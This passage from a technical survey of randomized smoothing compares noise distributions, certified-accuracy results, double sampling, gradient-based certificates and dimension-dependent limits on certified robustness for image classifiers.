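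| Exponent β | ℓ1 score | Largest possible ℓ1 score | ℓ2 score | Predicted ℓ2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.84 | no simple formula | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 2.74 | 3.03 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 2.43 | 2.68 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 2.26 | 2.46 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.22 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 1.73 | 1.71 |

#### The ℓ2 margin

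The ℓ2 score at β = 2.25 is 2.2081, 0.4% higher than the 2.1983 for Gaussian noise. The ℓ∞ scores are 0.0880 and 0.0879. These differences are too small to support a conclusion. Gaussian noise has the same certified radius in ℓ1 as in ℓ2, so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 scores should be equal, but they are 2.26 and 2.20, a gap six times the ℓ2 difference between β = 2.25 and Gaussian noise.

Theory also favors the Gaussian, which has the lowest Fisher information among noises with a given variance. With many independent entries and the same p, no other exponent can therefore give a larger ℓ2 radius, and β = 2.25 gives one about 0.6% smaller. To give a larger radius, β = 2.25 would have to raise p by making the images easier to classify.

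Later work has not settled on a better exponent. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) repeats the search with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, at standard deviation 1. It also finds that Laplace and Gaussian noise are not optimal, but favours smaller exponents in all three norms, whereas UniCR's best ℓ2 exponent was above 2. Noises that are not independent across entries may offer little improvement over Gaussian noise. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives a radius formula for one family of exponential noises and shows that it approaches the ordinary Gaussian formula as the dimension grows.

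#### Why the ℓ1 results differ

Yang and colleagues found that the flattest noise was best against ℓ1 attacks, but the MNIST search found nearly the opposite. Hong and colleagues partly explain the difference. MNIST is easy, so p is nearly always close to 1, where heavy tails give the larger radius. For the exponents from 1 to 5 in the table, the ℓ1 score is 91% to 94% of the largest possible score. The search therefore mostly ranked the noises by the radius they certify when the vote is unanimous.

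The range of noise levels also meant that uniform noise could not win. With a standard deviation of at most 1, uniform noise cannot certify any radius above 1.73, so even a perfect network would have scored below the 2.74 recorded for Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues let the standard deviation of uniform noise go up to 3.5, where its ceiling is 6.06. The grid also stopped at β = 5, short of the uniform limit.

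The choice of network also matters, because Yang and colleagues found no training advantage for uniform noise on fully connected networks. The two ℓ1 results are compatible given these differences. Heavy tails help on an easy task with a modest limit on the noise, and flat noise helps on a harder task where p is often well below 0.93.

A further weakness of the score for β = 0.75 is that this density is not log-concave, so its quantile is not a safe radius. The growth-rate method of Yang and colleagues gives a proven ℓ1 radius of only 1.10 at p = 0.993, compared with 3.03 for Laplace noise. The true radius may be well above 1.10, but the 3% lead of β = 0.75 over Laplace noise could also arise because UniCR's search missed shifts away from the axes.

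### Recent certified accuracy

Better base classifiers, rather than new noises, have raised certified accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations well above 2020 levels. The leading approach still adds Gaussian noise, then removes much of it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) before a large pretrained network classifies the result.

Sun and colleagues ran this method, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, with 10,000 samples per image. On ImageNet, noise of standard deviation 0.5 gave certified accuracy of 74.4% at radius 0, 64.4% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had reached 46% at radius 0.5 with the same noise level. Using 10,000 samples still limits the certified radius to 3.2 standard deviations, or 1.6 here, so certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was zero. Doubling the standard deviation raised it to 24.0% but cut accuracy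 at radius 0 to 56.0%.

Their own method chooses between the two Gaussian noise levels for each image. This single system reached 74.0% at radius 0, 60.6% at 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. An earlier adaptive method, Multiscale, remained ahead at radius 2.0, with 25.2% against 17.0%.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's errors. On MNIST, this gave a certified accuracy of 92.0% at ℓ2 radius 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method.

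The Gaussian radius is the same in ℓ1 as in ℓ2, so these models also have ℓ1 certificates, which we can compare with the older ones for uniform noise. The table shows the best result at each radius among the fixed noise levels that Sun and colleagues tested without further training.

| ℓ1 radius | ImageNet, Gaussian with diffusion | ImageNet, uniform (2020) | CIFAR-10, Gaussian with diffusion | CIFAR-10, uniform (2020) |
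|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 55% | 57.0% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 49% | 28.6% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 46% | 11.2% | 51% |
| 2.0 | 24.0% | 42% | 4.9% | 43% |

The comparison is rough because the Gaussian models had far larger networks but a tenth of the samples. Even so, a small network with uniform noise did better at every radius on CIFAR-10 and from radius 1.5 upward on ImageNet. For ℓ1 attacks of that size, the choice of noise mattered more than several years of progress in classifiers.

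Diffusion models normally learn to remove Gaussian noise, so using them as denoisers gives Gaussian smoothing an advantage unrelated to its certificate. A denoiser for uniform noise would probably need its own training. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on one noise and tested them on another of the same variance, accuracy was always highest when the training and test noise matched.

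## What the top-class probability leaves out

A tight radius is the largest that the top-class probability p alone can justify. A particular model's true radius, the length of the shortest shift that changes its smoothed prediction, may be much larger.

### How far the certificate falls short

With a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the two radii are equal. Suppose f separates two classes by a plane at distance D from x. The noisy input stays on x's side of the plane with probability p = Φ(D/σ), so R = σΦ⁻¹(p) = D. Cohen and colleagues point out that smoothing a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, so some shift just longer than D changes the prediction.

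Neural networks are not linear, so the same researchers used a gradient-based attack to estimate the gap between the certified and true radii. They attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 on images that it classified correctly with a certified radius R. The attack changed the prediction within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so about half the images have a true radius below 2R. For the rest, either the true radius is larger or the attack was too weak to find a smaller perturbation that changes the prediction.

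A large gap can arise when the boundary has a corner. Suppose f returns another class only where k chosen entries of the noise all exceed the same cutoff, and the cutoff is set so that p = 0.9. The other class fills a half-space when k = 1 and a corner pointing towards x when k is larger. In the corner case, the shortest shift that changes the prediction moves all k entries equally.

| Entries k | Certified radius | True radius |
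|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| 2 | 1.28σ | 1.45σ |
| 10 | 1.28σ | 2.14σ |
| 100 | 1.28σ | 4.62σ |

All four classifiers have the same p and therefore the same certificate.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, prove a related result for noise that is uniform over an ℓ2 ball of radius r, when the other class fills a cone with its tip at x. They compare the winning class's true lowest probability after a shift of length ε with the lower bound that p alone guarantees. The two are equal when the angle between the cone's axis and its side is arccos(ε/2r), which makes the cone nearly flat for a small shift. The difference grows steadily as the cone narrows.

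If the cone shrinks to a line, f returns the winning class almost everywhere, so the true probability is 1 after any shift. The guaranteed probability, however, is only the share of the ball that still overlaps its shifted copy. For a shift of r/10, this share is 0.93 in three dimensions, 0.62 in 100 and about 0.006 in 3,072, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Part of this gap comes from the bounded noise, which gives no information about f outside the ball. Gaussian noise would certify any radius at p = 1, although the table above shows that Gaussian noise misses corners too.

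Ettedgui and colleagues looked for such gaps in real networks by comparing votes under two concentric balls of noise. If the certificate is exact at an image, enlarging the ball slightly must lower the winning class's probability. They enlarged the radius by 0.05 on CIFAR-10 models trained with uniform noise, and the probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. But the count includes rises of any size, and if the two probabilities were equal, sampling error alone would produce a rise about half the time. The result suggests that gaps are common but does not measure them.

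### One constraint for each noise

A second noise distribution can reveal what p misses. The smoothed classifier still votes under the original noise q, and the extra noise serves only to learn more about f during certification. Suppose one samples noises with densities q₁, …, qₙ around x, the first of which is q, and finds that f returns the winning class with probabilities of at least a₁, …, aₙ. The worst case for a shift δ is now

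the minimum of ∫ h(z) q(z − δ) dz, over all h with values from 0 to 1 and ∫ h(z) qᵢ(z) dz ≥ aᵢ for every i.

Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé generalized the Neyman–Pearson lemma to problems of this kind in 1952. The worst-case classifier h* returns the winning class where

q(z − δ) ≤ k₁q₁(z) + … + kₙqₙ(z),

with weights kᵢ ≥ 0 chosen so that h* meets every constraint exactly. With one noise, this is the familiar rule L ≤ t. The proof also barely changes. For any competitor h, the product of h(z) − h*(z) and q(z − δ) − Σ kᵢqᵢ(z) is never negative, and integrating it gives

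(shifted probability of h) − (shifted probability of h*) ≥ Σ kᵢ (∫ h(z) qᵢ(z) dz − aᵢ) ≥ 0.

In the earlier example with four regions, the clean probabilities of A, B, C and D were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the shifted ones were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier returned the winning class on A, B and half of C, and its shifted probability of 0.45 was too low to certify the shift. If a second noise lands in C half the time and in D half the time, and f returns the winning class with probability 0.6 under it, that worst case is ruled out, because it would return the class with probability only 0.25. The new worst case returns the winning class on A, 60% of B, all of C and 20% of D. Its shifted probability is 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.6, which certifies the shift.

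Adding a constraint cannot enlarge the set of possible classifiers, so the certificate never gets worse, apart from sampling error. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that for uniform noise on a cube, enough extra noises bring the guaranteed probability as close as desired to the true one. They prove this by dividing the space into small cubes and sampling each one separately. Even splitting each axis in two would produce about 10^925 cubes for a CIFAR-10 image.

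Prior knowledge can reduce this number sharply. If the other class is known to fill a cone with its tip at x, two concentric noises determine the cone's angle and therefore the exact answer. But nobody knows the shape of a real network's boundary in advance.

Each extra noise needs its own runs of the base classifier, and finding the weights kᵢ is a hard optimization problem. With n uniform noises, there are at most 2ⁿ candidate regions to try. With Gaussian noises of different widths, sampling in two dimensions instead of d is enough to compute the probabilities needed to fit the weights. Ettedgui and colleagues leave a practical implementation to later work.

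### Double sampling

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) made the idea practical by using one additional noise distribution. On ImageNet, this second distribution is the smoothing noise restricted to vectors of length at most T. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it is the same kind of noise as the smoothing noise but with a standard deviation 20% smaller, which worked better on those datasets.

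The restricted noise helps because it can rule out the worst-case classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. For Gaussian noise with p = 0.9, that classifier returns another class beyond a plane 1.28σ from x. In high dimensions, shortening the noise vectors slightly hardly changes how often they cross this plane, so about 10% of the restricted noise would also cross it. If f instead returns the winning class on all of the restricted noise, its errors must come from the longer noise vectors, so f cannot be the worst-case classifier.

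#### The square-root theorem

With a suitable smoothing noise, this information can make the ℓ2 radius grow with dimension. The noise has density proportional to

‖z‖₂^(−2k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/2τ²),

where τ keeps the average squared length at dσ², as for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The theorem assumes that f returns the correct class on essentially every noise vector in a ball around x that holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. If k lies between d/2 − 15 and d/2, double sampling then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

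0.02σ√d

for all sufficiently large d. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ whatever the dimension, or about 2.6 brightness levels at σ = 0.5. For an ImageNet image, that is about six times the ordinary Gaussian radius at p = 0.9. For a CIFAR-10 image it is slightly less than the ordinary radius.

Setting k near d/2 spreads out the lengths of the noise vectors. Ordinary Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length, about σ√d, so a shift proportional to √d moves almost all of them out of the ball where f is known to be correct. With k = d/2 − 4, the value used for ImageNet, the standard deviation of the squared length is half its mean, compared with 0.4% of the mean for Gaussian noise, so many vectors are short enough to stay inside the ball after the shift. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that without k near d/2, no certification method can reach a radius proportional to √d under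 the same assumption.

No finite sample can confirm that f is correct everywhere in the ball. In simulations, allowing for sampling error quickly suppressed the growth with √d, but double sampling still certified more than the ordinary method.

#### Results with a fixed sample budget

The experiments used 100,000 samples for both methods. Double sampling used half of them for each noise distribution, so it needed no extra runs of the base classifier, and it split α = 0.001 equally between the two estimates. A lower bound on the second probability isn't always safe when the optimization treats both probabilities as exact, so the procedure computes an interval for each and uses the pair of values in those intervals that gives the lowest shifted probability. It then finds the two weights by binary search, using one-dimensional integrals.

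The table shows certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy images, with both methods using the same smoothing noise.

| Dataset | Radius 1.0, ordinary | Radius 1.0, double | Radius 2.0, ordinary | Radius 2.0, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.4% | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 33.2% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Double sampling also helped with two stronger training methods. In another ImageNet test, it roughly doubled the certified radius, but the network had been trained on ordinary Gaussian noise and smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise. Training on the same noise used for smoothing raises certified accuracy and reduces the gain from the second noise.

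Despite these gains, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Gaussian smoothing, with strong training and the ordinary certificate, did as well as double sampling or slightly better. They attribute this to existing training methods, which all suit the ordinary certificate.

### Adding the gradient

The value p also leaves out the gradient of the top-class probability at x. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, derive the best radius for Gaussian noise given both p and the length of this gradient. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma for the same purpose.

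Under Gaussian noise, σ² times the gradient equals ∫ h(z) z q(z) dz. This is linear in h, so it can serve as a set of extra constraints. The worst-case classifier then returns the winning class where

L(z) ≤ k₀ + k·z,

for some number k₀ and vector k, whose entries can have either sign. Along the direction of the shift, L is an exponential curve and the right-hand side is a straight line when k is parallel to δ. The curve can lie below the line only on a single interval. The winning class therefore fills a slab between two parallel planes, with other classes on both sides.

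For a given p, the gradient is steepest when a single plane separates the top class from the others, and the radius is then still σΦ⁻¹(p). If the gradient is smaller, some of the other classes' probability must lie on the far side of x, where it does not help the attacker. For p = 0.9, the radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.43σ at half the maximum gradient and to 1.64σ at zero gradient. At zero gradient, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ for p = 0.6, but only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ for p = 0.99.

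The gain is small because the other classes only need to balance on two opposite sides of x for the gradient to be zero, and half of their probability can then still lie in the attacker's direction. The certificate is tight, so no analysis of the same two numbers could improve it.

Estimating the gradient is expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues estimate its squared length from pairs of noisy copies, by multiplying the two outputs of f by the dot product of the two noise vectors. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to d. They credit *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* with a better estimator, for which the number grows with √d. They illustrate their method at the size of MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with 100 million samples, a thousand times the usual number. A safe certificate needs an upper bound on the gradient, because a steeper gradient gives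 a smaller radius. (The paper says "lower bound" at one point, which must be a slip.)

Their alternative, Gaussian dipole smoothing, gives a similar guarantee without this explicit dependence on dimension. It improved certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only marginally.

### Restricting the attacker to valid images

Voracek and Hein's larger ℓ1 certificates, described earlier, use the fact that every entry of an attacked image must lie between 0 and 1. This is a constraint on the attacker rather than on f, and using it requires no retraining or new noise.

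For uniform noise of half-width λ, the overlap formula limits how much this can help. A shift δ leaves an overlap of at most exp(−‖δ‖₁/2λ), however the attacker divides it among the entries. The prediction is safe only while the overlap exceeds 3/2 − p, so the radius cannot exceed

−2λ log(3/2 − p).

At p = 0.9 this is 1.02λ, compared with the standard 0.8λ. The gain is therefore at most 28%, and this limit rises to 39% as p approaches 1. There may be no gain at all when the standard radius is below 1, which at p = 0.9 means λ below 1.25, because changing one black or white pixel by that amount still gives a valid image.

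### A limit that no choice of noise removes

The 1/√d limit on ℓ∞ radii that Yang and colleagues proved is one case of a theorem for all the usual norms. Write the ℓs norm for the s-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^s. When d is large, certificates that use only class probabilities under noise cannot give nontrivial certified accuracy at radii beyond the order of

min(1, d^(1/s − 1/2)).

For ℓ1 and ℓ2 the limit stays at order 1. For larger s, it shrinks with dimension.

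| Norm | Limit | Value for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Value for ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 or ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ4 | d^(−1/4) | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ | d^(−1/2) | 0.018 | 0.0026 |

These values leave out a constant factor, so they show how the limit scales and are not exact maximum radii.

The theorem applies only if the smoothed classifier remains useful. With enough noise, one can certify a radius of any size, but distant inputs then produce nearly the same noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier gives nearly all inputs the same answer. The 1 in the formula is therefore relative to the distance at which inputs can still be told apart after smoothing.

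When the dimension d is large, Gaussian noise certifies the largest shift spread evenly over the entries, among noise distributions with independent entries and a given variance. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d standard deviations, where p is the top-class probability. Keeping this radius constant as d grows would require the noise's standard deviation to grow in proportion to √d.

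Higher resolution can make that much noise tolerable. In the construction by Cohen and colleagues described earlier, doubling an image's height and width doubles both σ and √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. In practice, tolerance to noise has not grown as fast as √d. ImageNet images have 49 times as many entries as CIFAR-10 images, so they need an ℓ2 radius seven times as large for the same ℓ∞ radius. In the double-sampling experiments, the ordinary certificate covered 18.9% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 1.0, but only 3.6% of ImageNet images at radius 3.0.

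A common ℓ∞ benchmark for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every entry by 8/255. Changing all 3,072 entries by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. In the same experiments, the best ordinary certified accuracy at radius 1.75 was 17.0%, and double sampling raised it to 18.7%.

#### Which methods escape

The theorem's limit still applies when the base classifier is better. The diffusion denoisers described earlier raise p, but the certificate still uses only p. Choosing different noise for each image doesn't avoid the limit either, because the theorem allows the noise to depend on the input in any way. It therefore also covers the splitting noise of Levine and Feizi and the 2025 method of Sun, Mao and Vechev, which selects a noise level for each image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), which appeared at about the same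 time as the theorem, proves narrower limits that apply to particular families of noise, with stronger ones for noise that is uniform over an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball.

Knowing the gradient in addition to p does not change how the radius scales with d. Even when the gradient is zero, the ℓ2 radius stays below σΦ⁻¹((1 + p)/2), which does not grow with d. Restricting the attacker to valid images does not help against small ℓ∞ attacks, because the attacker can always change each entry by up to 1/2 in at least one direction and stay in the valid range.

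Double sampling can avoid the theorem's limit because the second probability rules out classifiers that the theorem has to allow. Its 0.02σ√d radius depends on f being correct throughout a large ball of noise, so it avoids the limit only for networks that meet this condition. The cube-by-cube method of Ettedgui and colleagues avoids the limit for any network, but it requires an infeasible amount of computation.

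Certificates can also go beyond the top-class probability by using the network's internal structure. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines smoothing with a bound on how fast the base classifier's scores can change. If a score can change by at most K per unit of distance, its average under noise can change no faster. An average score of m then stays above 1/2 for every shift shorter than (m − 1/2)/K, measured in the norm used for K. *LipNeXt* (2026) certifies its networks with such a bound alone, without noise. Both approaches require a proof of the bound K for the particular network, so they cannot treat f as a black box.
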